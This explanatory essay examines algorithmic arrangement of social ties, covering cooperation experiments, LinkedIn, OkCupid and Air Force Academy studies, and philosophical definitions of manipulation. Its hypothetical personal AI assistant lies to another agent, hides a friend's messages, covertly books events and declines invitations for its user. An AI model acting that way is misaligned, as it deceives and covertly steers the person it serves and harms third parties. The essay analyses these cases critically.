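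Zhu also found that players who took longer to choose were more likely to switch in the next round, presumably because they had been torn. Hesitation may therefore help identify defectors who could change. Slower cooperators were also somewhat more willing to link to a defector, though this result was less robust. Zhu suggests that software could use hesitation to pick promising pairs of cooperators and defectors, so that fewer people get cut off. Some defectors would cooperate if linked to cooperators, but cutting them off leaves them with other defectors. This is still only a proposal, and the software would have to track how long people hesitate as well as what they choose.

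### Who gained from the planner

The planner's groups ended up richer than the others and with little inequality. But the average payoff for defecting never fell below the average payoff for cooperating, so most people cooperated even though they could have earned more by defecting. McKee and colleagues think that a preference for fairness and a wish to do as others do probably contributed. A threat of exclusion can't be the whole explanation, since the planner kept linking defectors to other people instead of excluding them.

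Each link to a defector cost a cooperator $0.05 a round and earned nothing in return, so the planner was using some people's money to improve other people's behaviour. The group benefited, and many of those cooperators probably did too, because they lived among more cooperative people than they would have otherwise. Still, an assistant that worked for only one cooperator, as Nadia's assistant works only for her, would often have advised cutting the link.

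The players could refuse any recommendation, which McKee and colleagues present as a way of respecting their autonomy. The researchers also suggest letting people opt out of dealing with the planner altogether and having a language model explain the planner's policy to the group. Refusing a single link gives players less control than either, because they can do it without knowing the planner's goal. The rule is simple, so it would be fairly easy to explain that the planner introduces defectors to cooperators early on and separates them later if the defectors don't change.

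### Later work

Much of the later work on this idea uses simulations or mathematics. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, calculated how many bots a network needs if the bots can't change links and influence people only by how they play. For bots that play tit-for-tat, the smallest share that makes cooperation the more common choice in the long run is ((*c*/*b*)*k* − 1)/(*k* − 1), where *c* is now the cost of cooperating, *b* is the benefit to a neighbour and *k* is the number of neighbours. With a cost of $0.05, a benefit of $0.10 and four neighbours, this share is a third of the network.

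In Shirado and Christakis's last experiment, the bot was one of 17 members. The comparison with the model is rough, because the people in the model just imitate neighbours who are doing well, but it suggests how much more a bot can achieve if it can influence who is linked to whom. In one set of Fu and colleagues' simulations, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. Beyond that, the bots separated the cooperators and stopped cooperation from spreading.

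*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) describes another planner trained by reinforcement learning, which redistributes resources instead of rearranging links. The planner improved cooperation in the simulation where it was trained, a much easier test than a group of real people.

A planner trained on language models, instead of the simple simulated players that McKee and colleagues used, could learn a strategy that fails with humans. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a language model playing a similar game reproduced the way cooperation in a human group first declines and then levels off. But it did not reproduce how individual people respond to what their neighbours have just done, which a planner has to predict.

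No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the main test, in which software changes the links between people and researchers measure the effect on the group. The closest experiments study how people treat bots. Jiang (2025) ran three experiments in which 975 people chose partners from a mix of humans and bots. The bots were more generous than the humans, but people did not prefer the bots when they couldn't tell which partners were bots. When the researchers revealed who was a bot, people chose the bots less often at first, then more often as they learned how each kind of partner behaved.

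Other experiments suggest that visible bots can reduce cooperation. In experiments with 4,171 people, Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that those who thought they were playing with a bot cooperated less, both in that game and later with a new human partner. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, people helped each other less in networks that they knew contained bots, largely because they thought bots deserved less help. Shirado and Christakis's visible bots did not have this effect, perhaps because they helped people drop partners who took advantage of them.

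Shirado has since studied people's conversations as well as the links between them. In an experiment he described in his 2025 talk, pairs of people chatted with the help of suggested messages before playing a cooperation game. Some suggestions drew only on the user's own survey answers, while others also used the partner's answers and whether the two belonged to the same group. Shirado said the second kind changed how people said things but not what they said. An assistant could likewise change how Nadia and Ruth say things to each other without changing how often they talk.

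### What the games leave out

The players in these games knew each other by labels such as "j2" and spent less than half an hour together. All links were worth the same, so a new one could fully replace an old one. When someone cut a link, the other person lost at most $0.10 a round. The players weren't friends, so the games can't measure what it is like to lose a friend.

Defecting was also unambiguous, and the game accurately reported it to the person deciding about the link. But Ruth's borrowing might be taking advantage of Nadia, or it might be part of an old arrangement in which each helps the other when she can.

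People also made every change to the links between them, while the bots and the planner could only choose which options to offer. Similar software could suggest that Nadia see less of Ruth without explaining why it was suggesting this now, but it couldn't make Ruth's messages less visible, invent a compliment or turn down an introduction on Nadia's behalf. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an assistant that acts without asking.

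The assumption that people want to be linked to cooperators may not hold for friendship. *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship* (Samu, Piras and colleagues, 2025) measured how 420 pupils in twenty Italian primary school classes behaved in similar games with real rewards, and mapped the friendships in each class. Cooperative children did not gain more friends, although generous and selfish children tended to avoid each other.

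Another problem is that the games are short. Thirty rounds are enough for a group to settle into cooperating, but too few to show whether people who have had software choose their company for years would still know how to choose it themselves. Field experiments on real ties can answer only part of that question. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions how brief experiments relate to long-term change and how software that selects people's social ties affects the norms they come to share.

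## What happened when institutions arranged real people's relationships?

LinkedIn, the dating site OkCupid and the US Air Force Academy have each experimented on ties between real people, with jobs, dates and university grades at stake. On LinkedIn, moderately distant acquaintances were the most useful new contacts for finding a job. OkCupid got badly matched people talking by telling them they were well matched. The Academy regrouped its first-year students to help the weakest, but the weakest students' grades fell.

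### LinkedIn's suggested contacts

LinkedIn, a social network for work, suggests new contacts through a feature called "People You May Know." To choose them, the software estimates how likely a member is to invite each person, how likely that person is to accept, and how much the two would interact afterwards. In tests on over 4 million members in 2015 and over 16 million in 2019, LinkedIn randomly gave members different versions of this software. The versions differed in how many distant acquaintances they led people to add.

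LinkedIn designed the tests to make its suggestions more relevant, according to a 2022 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. After the first round, researchers at LinkedIn and MIT realised that the results could also test the strength of weak ties, a famous sociological theory that Mark Granovetter set out in 1973. It holds that distant acquaintances (weak ties) are more useful for finding work than close friends (strong ties). Close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news, while an acquaintance moves in other circles and may hear of jobs that close friends don't.

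The researchers measured the strength of a tie by how often the two people messaged each other and, separately, by how much their circles overlapped. They calculated the overlap as *M*/(*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2), where *M* is the number of contacts the two people share, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of contacts each has. Subtracting 2 leaves out the two people themselves. If one person has 100 contacts, the other has 150 and they share 10, the overlap is 10/238, or about 4%. If they share 30, it is 30/218, or about 14%.

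A tie counted as leading to a job if, at least a year after two people connected, one of them joined a company where the other already worked. This doesn't prove that the acquaintance helped. But random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of a new tie from the character of the person who formed it, such as ambition, which may lead people both to collect acquaintances and to change jobs often.

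Strong ties looked more useful when the researchers ignored the random assignment, but weak ties came out about twice as effective as strong ones when they used it. The weakest ties led to the most job moves when the researchers measured tie strength by messages. When they measured it by shared contacts, moderately weak ties did best, with the chance of a job rising up to about ten shared contacts and then falling. A plausible reason is that someone with no shared contacts may hear of different jobs but has little reason to pass the news on or put in a good word, though the experiments did not test that explanation.

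Members in the 2019 tests formed about 2 billion new ties and started 600,000 new jobs, but those totals include ties and jobs that the changes didn't cause. The main results about jobs come from the 2015 tests. A single tie had well under a 1% chance of leading to a job, so the software could affect many careers across millions of people without anyone noticing an effect on their own.

The effect of weak ties also varied by industry. In the 2019 tests, weak ties led to more job applications in industries that use a lot of software, and strong ties led to more in industries that use little. If LinkedIn favoured weak ties for everyone, it would probably help programmers more than people in less digital trades. If Nadia's assistant judged her life by her job prospects, these findings would give it a reason to favour new acquaintances over Ruth, but it could not learn from the results who makes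 a good friend.

### What LinkedIn owed its members

Members could ignore any suggestion, and the other person could decline the invitation. But members didn't know that LinkedIn was varying the suggestions to see what happened. In its privacy policy, LinkedIn said it might use their data to research workplace trends. It also promised that outside researchers would not be able to "experiment or perform tests on our members", but didn't mention that it might do so itself.

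Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre for data ethics at Marquette University, objected that some users seemed to have had better access to jobs than others. LinkedIn replied that it had kept to its user agreement and had answered research questions "without any experimentation on members", although the published results of the tests refer to "experimental subjects". Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist who worked on the research, said that the tests had put nobody at a disadvantage in finding a job. Sinan Aral, the MIT professor who led the research, argued that LinkedIn was trying to learn what worked and then give everyone a better algorithm.

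Rajkumar's defence is hard to reconcile with his own results. If moderately weak ties help people find jobs, members who got fewer of them had slightly worse prospects. A more convincing defence is that nobody knew beforehand which version was best, so LinkedIn did not knowingly give anyone a worse one. Aral's argument depends on members benefiting later. By the time of the report, LinkedIn had used the findings in other features, including one that tells members when a contact is hiring, but had not used them to change "People You May Know".

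MIT's ethics board approved the research, but the researchers had the idea for it only after the first round of tests, so the board can't have reviewed that round for them in advance. The researchers also counted job moves without testing whether more people ended up in work. When one member gets a job through an acquaintance, another applicant doesn't get it, and the research didn't look at those other applicants.

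### OkCupid's false match scores

In 2014, Facebook faced a backlash for altering the posts that 689,003 people saw for a week, to test whether moods spread. Christian Rudder, a co-founder of OkCupid, defended such tests in a blog post, *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (2014). He argued that every website experiments on its users, and described some of OkCupid's own experiments.

The most controversial one involved the match percentage, which tells two users how compatible they are. Users answer questions about themselves, say what answers they want from a partner, and rate how much each question matters, from 0 points for "irrelevant" to 250 for "mandatory". *OKCupid* (Malysz, 2016) explains how the site turns this into a score. The site calculates the share of possible points each person earns from the other, multiplies the two shares and takes the square root. If one person would be 90%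 satisfied and the other only 10%, the match is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A simple average would give 50%, which would overstate the match for the less satisfied person.

The match percentage was good at predicting who would talk to whom, but Rudder worried that it might work only because people believed it. OkCupid therefore told some pairs with a true match of 30% that they were a 90% match, and told some good matches that they were bad ones. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) reports that the site also included pairs with a true match of 60%, and that it chose the displayed score at random, so the score was wrong two-thirds of the time.

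The false scores had a small effect on first messages. Users with a true match of 30% sent one 14.2% of the time when they saw the real score, and 16.9% of the time when they saw 90%. The effect on what followed was larger. OkCupid treated four messages as a real conversation, and the trade news site MediaPost reported how often users got that far:

| True match | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
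| 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 90% | 16% | 20% |

Malysz reads these figures as the chance that a first message grew into a conversation. That must be right, because only 16.9% of the pairs had a first message, so 17% of all the pairs could not have had a conversation. Multiplying this chance by the chance of a first message shows that, out of 1,000 badly matched pairs, about 14 would reach four messages if OkCupid told them the truth, and about 29 would if it lied to them.

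Among pairs told they were a 30% match, actually being a good match raised the chance of a conversation by 6 points. Among bad matches, being told they were a 90% match raised it by 7 points. Rudder concluded that if people could have only one of the two, the "mere myth of compatibility" worked just as well as the truth. Good matches talked less when they were falsely shown a low score. One user wrote under the post, "I hope you didn't cause me to miss out on a relationship".

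The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because Rudder published no sample sizes. In *#32*, an episode of WNYC Studios' podcast TLDR, he mentioned about 500 people who had sent messages. If they were the whole sample, spread evenly over the table, the gap between 10% and 17% would be about nine conversations, which could be chance. A four-message conversation is also much less than a relationship. Rudder saw a similar pattern in how often people swapped contact details, but those figures were noisier.

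An earlier OkCupid experiment suggests that contact of this kind can be fragile. One day in January 2013, the site removed everyone's photos for seven hours. Fewer people used the site, but they answered first messages 44% more often than normal, according to Fortune's *OkCupid We Experiment on Users Too* (2014). When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without them, and Rudder reported that these "melted away". He didn't report whether the conversations that began with a false score continued after the correction.

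The false scores resemble case 3, in which Nadia's assistant tells Tom's agent that she admires him. An even closer parallel is laboratory research by the psychologist Arthur Aron. PJ Vogt, one of the podcast's hosts, said it found that two strangers were much more likely to fall for each other if someone had told them that the other was attracted to them, whether or not it was true. Rudder doubted that laboratory research could show much about real life, but his own experiment is some evidence that the same effect occurs there.

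### Whether OkCupid could have asked first

OkCupid did not ask users beforehand or consider doing so. Rudder said people act differently once they know what researchers are studying. The podcast's other host, Alex Goldman, suggested emailing 500 users to ask if they would join an experiment that the site would explain afterwards. Rudder objected that this would not be informed consent, since users still wouldn't know what they were agreeing to. That is partly true, but the email would have let them refuse.

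Rudder also argued that testing was a way of honouring users' trust, because if the algorithm had been worse than random, OkCupid would have been harming everyone without knowing it. This is a good reason to run a test, but the test didn't have to involve lying. OkCupid could have hidden the score from some users and checked whether good matches still talked more. It had already hidden the text of people's profiles in another experiment.

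Rudder gave conflicting accounts of what OkCupid told users afterwards. In a footnote to the post, he wrote that the site had notified them of the correct percentage, and he told the podcast that everyone had been told. But in Firstpost's *OkCupid may face action from FTC for misleading couples* (2014), a Reuters story, he said that OkCupid had notified a "handful" of them. Perhaps he meant that the whole experiment involved only a handful of users. Users could also have received the correct percentage without learning that the first one was a deliberate lie.

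Rudder thought the worst possible outcome was "a stale conversation". Goldman was less sure, because one of the site's questions asks whether anyone is ever obliged to have sex, and a low score can warn a user about someone who answers yes. Rudder accepted that the false score had overridden such answers, but pointed out that this was one question among thousands.

Legal opinion was divided. American law, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and at least four experts told Reuters that OkCupid appeared to have broken this rule. Another lawyer thought the company could defend the experiment as a check that its service worked. Mary Engle of the FTC said it wasn't clear how consumers had been injured if the service was free. The FTC later brought a case against OkCupid, but it was about sharing users' photos and data, not match scores.

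Two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, wrote to the state's attorney general alleging that Facebook and OkCupid had broken a 2002 Maryland law on informed consent in research, MediaPost reported. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*. Grimmelmann (2015) extended the argument in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, objecting to the lack of institutional oversight as well as consent. OkCupid had no such oversight. When Goldman asked if the company had considered having an ethicist vet its experiments, Rudder joked about the salary and then said no.

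The public response was mild. More than a million people logged in over the next day or so, and Rudder said that OkCupid had received fewer than ten complaints. Perhaps few users minded, or few knew they might have been in the experiment. OkCupid's owner planned to keep experimenting, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *OkCupid admits to Facebook-style experimenting on customers*.

*Critical Condition* suggests that people don't object to company experiments as such. In its six studies, participants judged both company policies and experiments that tested them. If they thought all the policies were acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If they found one policy unacceptable, they also objected to the experiment, but less strongly than to the policy.

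By that standard, LinkedIn's tests are easier to accept than OkCupid's. Showing members a slightly different list of suggested contacts would be an unremarkable policy, but few people would accept a dating site that routinely lied about its scores. Still, people can only object to a policy if they understand what it does, and many LinkedIn members probably don't realise that the list can affect who gets a job.

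### The Air Force Academy's designed squadrons

About a fifth of students at the US Air Force Academy were on academic probation in the 2000s. Its leaders badly wanted to lower that figure, so they let three economists reorganise part of the student body. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) describes what happened.

First-year students at the Academy belong to squadrons of about 30. They live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and have little contact with students outside their squadron. The Academy normally assigns students to squadrons at random, while spreading groups such as women, ethnic minorities and athletes evenly. In earlier classes, academically weak students had earned better grades when they happened to have more squadron-mates with high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, a university entrance test.

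Carrell and colleagues estimated that a weak student's grade average would rise by 0.464 points, on a four-point scale, if the share of such squadron-mates went from zero to 100%. The average share for weak students was 28% in earlier classes and 38% in the new squadrons, an increase that should add only about 0.046 points.

About 2,700 students entered in 2007 and 2008. Half went into ordinary squadrons. For the other half, a program looked for the arrangement in which even the worst-placed weak student had as large a share of high scorers around them as possible. It put most weak students in squadrons with many strong ones and, to make room, moved many middling students into squadrons of their own.

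| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The fall among the weakest students is only just distinguishable from chance (p = 0.055). If the new squadrons had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about 5.5% of the time. The evidence that the prediction was wrong is much clearer. Carrell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations that assumed their model was correct, and the weakest students lost ground in only 39 of them. The middle group's unplanned gain (p = 0.041) is a little more certain than the weakest group's loss.

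### How the students regrouped

The researchers later asked students to name up to five study partners and up to five friends from their first year. About a quarter gave usable answers. Among weak students, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the ordinary ones. Picking partners at random would have produced 12.5 points of that gap, because the designed squadrons contained more weak students. The other 4.6 points came from the students' own choices.

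If weak students had chosen friends at random, the share of their friends with high verbal scores would have been about 11 percentage points higher in the designed squadrons than in the others. It was almost the same, even though the program had placed more high scorers near them. Strong students in the designed squadrons also tended to avoid weak ones.

The model failed because the 0.464 figure measured the effect of living near clever people in a randomly mixed squadron, with whatever friendships students formed there. A designed squadron brought together about 15 of the weakest students and 15 of the strongest, with few in between, so students in both groups could easily make friends with others like themselves. The program's prediction depended on students choosing friends the same way as before, but the program changed how they chose. Carrell and colleagues couldn't rule out a related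 explanation, that the middling students had been important in helping the weak ones.

The researchers had little warning of this. Some weak students in earlier classes had been surrounded by an even larger share of high scorers than those in the designed squadrons. A few earlier squadrons had also happened to be split between strong and weak students. The researchers later defined such a split in five ways, and under four of those definitions, weak students in split squadrons had done slightly better than average.

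An assistant could make the same mistake with Nadia. Its maker's data might show that people with a friend like Tom are happier, but those people mostly found their friends themselves, so the data can't show what happens when software picks one. The laboratory planner that raised cooperation by linking defectors to cooperators had an easier task, because its players could only accept or refuse the changes it offered, while the students could befriend anyone in the squadron.

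Carrell and colleagues don't report what the Academy told the students about the experiment. Students would have known that they had no say in their squadron, which was true every year, and they could see who was in it. But they would have struggled to work out the plan without everyone's test scores. They could undo the plan without knowing about it, just by choosing their own friends.

### Adam Smith's objection

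*The Man of System*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses the result with some pleasure and objects that such schemes treat people as means, by using the best students to improve the others. It connects the experiment to Adam Smith's description, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, of a "man of system" who is so in love with his plan for society that he thinks he can arrange people as a hand arranges chess pieces. He forgets that "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own".

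Smith's objection fits the Academy well, but it doesn't rule out all arranging. He adds that if people's own motion and the planner's point the same way, the game will go on "easily and harmoniously". On that view, the Academy's mistake was to rely on friendships the students didn't want. A better planner would look for arrangements people are already inclined to accept.

*Are You Really the Company You Keep?* (Brady, Insler and Rahman, 2014) analysed more than 100,000 grades from over 20,000 first-year students at the US Naval Academy, which had assigned them at random to companies, its version of squadrons. Having abler students in the company as a whole lowered a student's grades in science and mathematics, but having abler company-mates in the same course raised them, as long as the group was small.

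Brady and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A student cares about grades, *G*, and about being among similar people, *H*, and tries to maximise *G*^α*H*^(1−α), where α is the weight on grades. Mixing with abler students raises *G* but lowers *H*. Suppose the student has an ability of 10, grades are the square root of the sum of ability and any help received, and both aims have equal weight. Studying alone then gives a score of 5.6. Mixing with one student whose ability is 12 gives 5.3 if the help is worth as much as the gap in ability, but 5.8 if it is worth four times as much, as it might be when both are doing the same coursework. With four such students, the score falls to 3.6 even with the greater help, because the student feels too out of place. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a weak student might welcome one able study partner and avoid a squadron full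 of them.

A second reply to Smith is that institutions often can't avoid arranging people. The Academy has to put every student in some squadron, and LinkedIn has to list suggested contacts in some order. The experiments replaced one institutional arrangement with another, rather than disturbing a natural one. This reply works less well for Nadia's assistant, which has to put her messages in some order but doesn't need a plan for her friendship with Ruth.

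Unlike Smith's man of system, the Academy also tested its plan. It learned that the new squadrons were failing by comparing them with ordinary ones, where it had placed half the students. An assistant that steered Nadia away from Ruth couldn't also observe her without the steering, so if she became lonelier, it couldn't tell whether the steering was to blame.

The badly matched users in OkCupid's experiment wrote to each other voluntarily, because they wanted to meet someone compatible. OkCupid got the result it was testing for by changing what they believed about each other. A planner who is willing to lie can get people to follow a plan by choice, which Smith's chessboard comparison leaves out. People's willingness to go along with an arrangement therefore doesn't show that it is acceptable.

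## When does arranging a relationship count as manipulation?

OkCupid lied to its users about how well they matched, and most people would call that manipulation. Of the six things Nadia's assistant might do, only the false report in case 3 is a lie. Whether the others are manipulation depends on what the word means, which philosophers still dispute. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) describes manipulation as pervasive but not well understood.

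Calling something manipulation is normally a criticism, so the label matters, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant acted wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) separates the question of which kinds of influence are manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. The assistant could therefore be justified in manipulating Nadia, and it could also wrong her in some other way.

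### Four definitions

Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. A common example is a subliminal advertisement which, if such things worked, would make people buy a drink without thinking about it. Taken literally, this definition covers very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics, including guilt trips and exaggeration, and none of them bypasses reasoning completely. A looser definition counts any influence that isn't rational, but that would include dressing up for a first date.

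Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed instead that to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of ideals that people aim for: having true beliefs, attending to what is relevant, wanting what they think they have most reason to want, and feeling emotions that fit the situation. In one of his examples, Peter, Paul and Mary plan a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. The fitting response is to be sorry she can't come. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her, which he can do without saying anything false.

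For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer thinks is ideal, just as a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. The assistant in case 3 therefore lied even if its report later comes true. By the same rule, people who sincerely give bad advice are not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts this even for a sincere racist who stirs up fear, though he would condemn the racist on other grounds.

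*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an example that is a problem for this view. You love martinis but agree that you shouldn't drink tonight. Your friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them, and you stay sober. They have moved you towards a better decision, so on Noggle's view they haven't manipulated you. Susser and colleagues think that your friends have manipulated you, and that you would feel manipulated if you found out.

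Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. The influencer must intend to hide the influence, and the influence must work. People don't need to know everything that affects them, but they rely on certain assumptions, which hidden influence undermines. Smokers understand roughly why cigarette packets carry gruesome pictures. If they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put the pictures there to get people to drink instead, they would be right to feel manipulated. AI researchers often use a similar definition. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them.

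The main objection is that some manipulation is open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. The tactic can work even if she sees what he is doing. Susser and colleagues would answer that if she could have resisted, she was simply moved by a bad reason, and if she couldn't, he coerced her.

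Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, the same act stops counting as manipulation when the target sees through it by luck. In case 2, whether the assistant had manipulated Nadia could depend on whether she happened to read the guest list. This objection is less serious than it looks, because Susser and colleagues separately define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. The assistant's booking could be a manipulative practice even if Nadia saw through it.

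Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. This covers the father, but also a lot of ordinary selling and what many parents of small children do. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But calling something manipulation would then no longer imply that there was a problem with it.

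Other philosophers count pressure, such as nagging or sulking, as a form of manipulation in its own right. None of the six cases involves pressure.

### Four criteria for AI systems

Most of these definitions refer to what the influencer intends or cares about, which is hard to establish for software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore looks at four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

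An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's actions affect its reward and checking whether any path runs through a person's beliefs or behaviour. Suppose a company rewards Nadia's assistant for how content she seems each week, and Ruth's requests for money make Nadia less content. A path then runs from the order of Nadia's mail, through her friendship with Ruth, to the reward. The assistant may never learn to use this path, so the incentive alone doesn't show that the assistant is manipulating her.

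A system has intent, in this sense, if its behaviour is part of a reasoning or planning process aimed at some objective, which doesn't require anything like human consciousness. One sign of intent is that the system adapts to keep its influence. If Nadia starts reading her mail from the bottom up, and Ruth's messages then move to the middle, the assistant is probably trying to keep Nadia from noticing them. Checking for this kind of adaptation would help distinguish hostile from innocent sorting in case 4.

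Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but they find it hard to say what a person has to be unaware of. Nadia knows that her assistant books events, but not what it is trying to achieve by booking this one. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

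Harm is the hardest criterion to apply. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition to case 2 would mean knowing how Nadia's year would have gone without Tom and deciding which year was better. Carroll and colleagues also point out that some manipulation seems to benefit people, so they don't require manipulation to be harmful.

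Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can manipulate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, while another option is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to stop it from manipulating people. *Manipulative Machines* tentatively favours changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of such systems. The choice matters little to Nadia, since either way she doesn't know why she is at the event.

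### How the definitions apply to the six cases

The assistant chooses every step to improve Nadia's life, so incentive and intent are assumed in every case in the table. The last column covers Carroll and colleagues' other two criteria. The second column uses the literal version of bypassing reason. The assistant might be manipulating Tom in case 3 and Nadia in the other cases.

| Case | Bypasses reason | Trickery | Hidden influence | Careless influence | Covert? Harmful? |
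|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests Tom | No | No | No | No, if it explains in order to show her reasons | Neither |
| 2. Books the event | No | If it wants her to think the meeting is chance | Yes, if it means to hide its reason | For going, yes; for liking Tom, perhaps not | Covert, probably harmless |
| 3. Reports admiration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covert, may harm Tom |
| 4. Sinks the messages | Yes | If it thinks they deserve her attention | Yes, if it means to hide the sorting | Yes | Covert, harms Ruth and perhaps Nadia |
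| 5. Selects a fact | No | If it thinks the selection is misleading | Yes, if it means to hide its purpose | Yes | Covert, harms Ruth |
| 6. Declines for her | Unclear | If it wants her to think nobody asked | Unclear | Unclear | Covert, harm depends on whom she missed |

Even the open suggestion in case 1 could be manipulative on Klenk's definition. Suppose the assistant explains its suggestions only because its maker found that people accept more of them that way. It would be indifferent to whether Nadia sees good reasons, although its message might match an honest one word for word. The messages would differ if a vague or misleading explanation later turned out to work better, because this assistant would switch to it.

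The selected fact in case 5 shows how much Noggle's definition depends on what the influencer believes. Carroll and colleagues note that you can keep someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. If the assistant sincerely thinks that Ruth is using Nadia and that this fact shows it, Noggle would count mentioning it as counsel. But he counts deliberately leaving out relevant information as trickery, so the assistant is manipulating Nadia if it knowingly withholds things in Ruth's favour that ought to affect Nadia's judgement.

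Nadia's assistant in case 4 has to put some messages last, but that doesn't entitle it to sink messages to end her friendship with Ruth. People defend nudges by arguing similarly that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

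Case 6 involves the most secrecy of the six cases and is the hardest to fit to any definition. Manipulation usually means influencing someone's decision, but Nadia doesn't make one, because the assistant answers for her. The assistant also doesn't coerce her in the usual sense, which involves openly leaving someone with only one acceptable option, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could exert coercive power over users who depend on it by hiding results. A simpler objection is that the decision was Nadia's to make. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. Whether or not that is true in general, it fits this case well, and the assistant's conduct would be no better if it weren't manipulation.

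### The silent booking

In case 2, the assistant says nothing false and takes away no options. Nadia can see the event in her calendar, and she can skip it, leave early or avoid Tom. But if she meets him there, she will think they met by chance.

Noggle gives one reason not to call this manipulation. He distinguishes changing a person from changing her circumstances, which he calls "maneuvering", and compares the difference to that between riding a horse and herding cattle. The assistant only changes where Nadia spends an evening, and leaves her to form her own opinion of Tom.

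Changing someone's surroundings can be a way of changing their mind, especially if the arranger intends them to misunderstand what they see. In *Othello*, Iago plants a false belief in Othello's mind by making sure that Desdemona's handkerchief turns up where it will make him suspicious.

So it matters why the assistant stays silent. Perhaps it didn't think the reason was worth mentioning, and would tell Nadia if she asked. Noggle would not count this as manipulation, and Susser and colleagues would probably agree, since their definition requires the influencer to hide the influence intentionally. Or perhaps the assistant expects her to like Tom more if the meeting seems like a coincidence. In that case the plan would exploit Nadia's assumption that her assistant picks events for their subject, time and place, and both definitions would count the booking as manipulation.

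A useful test is whether the plan would still work if Nadia got a one-line note saying that Tom will be there and that the two of them might get on. If so, leaving out the note is a minor fault, but otherwise the plan depends on her ignorance. The philosopher Alan Strudler thinks it counts as manipulation if a chain of events "has the desired effect only because the person is unaware of that chain".

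The booking is also unusual because it gives Nadia evidence about Tom. On Klenk's definition, the assistant is careless about why she goes, since the calendar entry doesn't give her the real reason. But meeting Tom is one of the best ways for her to find out whether there are reasons to like him, and she may find him dull. That makes the booking better than the false report or the selected fact, which both give a distorted picture. The evidence may still be skewed, because an assistant that knows Tom is at his best at quiz nights can book her into one.

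Case 2 is worse than the martini example in one respect. The martini drinker had already decided it would be better not to drink, and the friends helped with that, but Nadia has never said she wants to see more of Tom. If the friends were manipulating the drinker, an assistant that deliberately hides its reason for the booking is manipulating Nadia.

### Whether a good end makes a difference

A good end may stop an influence from being manipulation at all. Noggle's definition allows this to some extent. He thinks that someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener feels as sad about them as they should, isn't manipulating the listener. The philosopher Anne Barnhill limits manipulation to influence that makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in the circumstances. On her definition,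 an influence that is good for Nadia might not count as manipulation.

For Noggle, though, the good end has to concern how the person thinks and feels, not just how her life turns out. He accepts that a benevolent person might temporarily mislead someone when nothing else would bring them to a better state of mind. He still calls this manipulation, although he thinks it may sometimes be permissible. The lie to Tom in case 3 therefore counts as manipulation even if it makes everyone happy.

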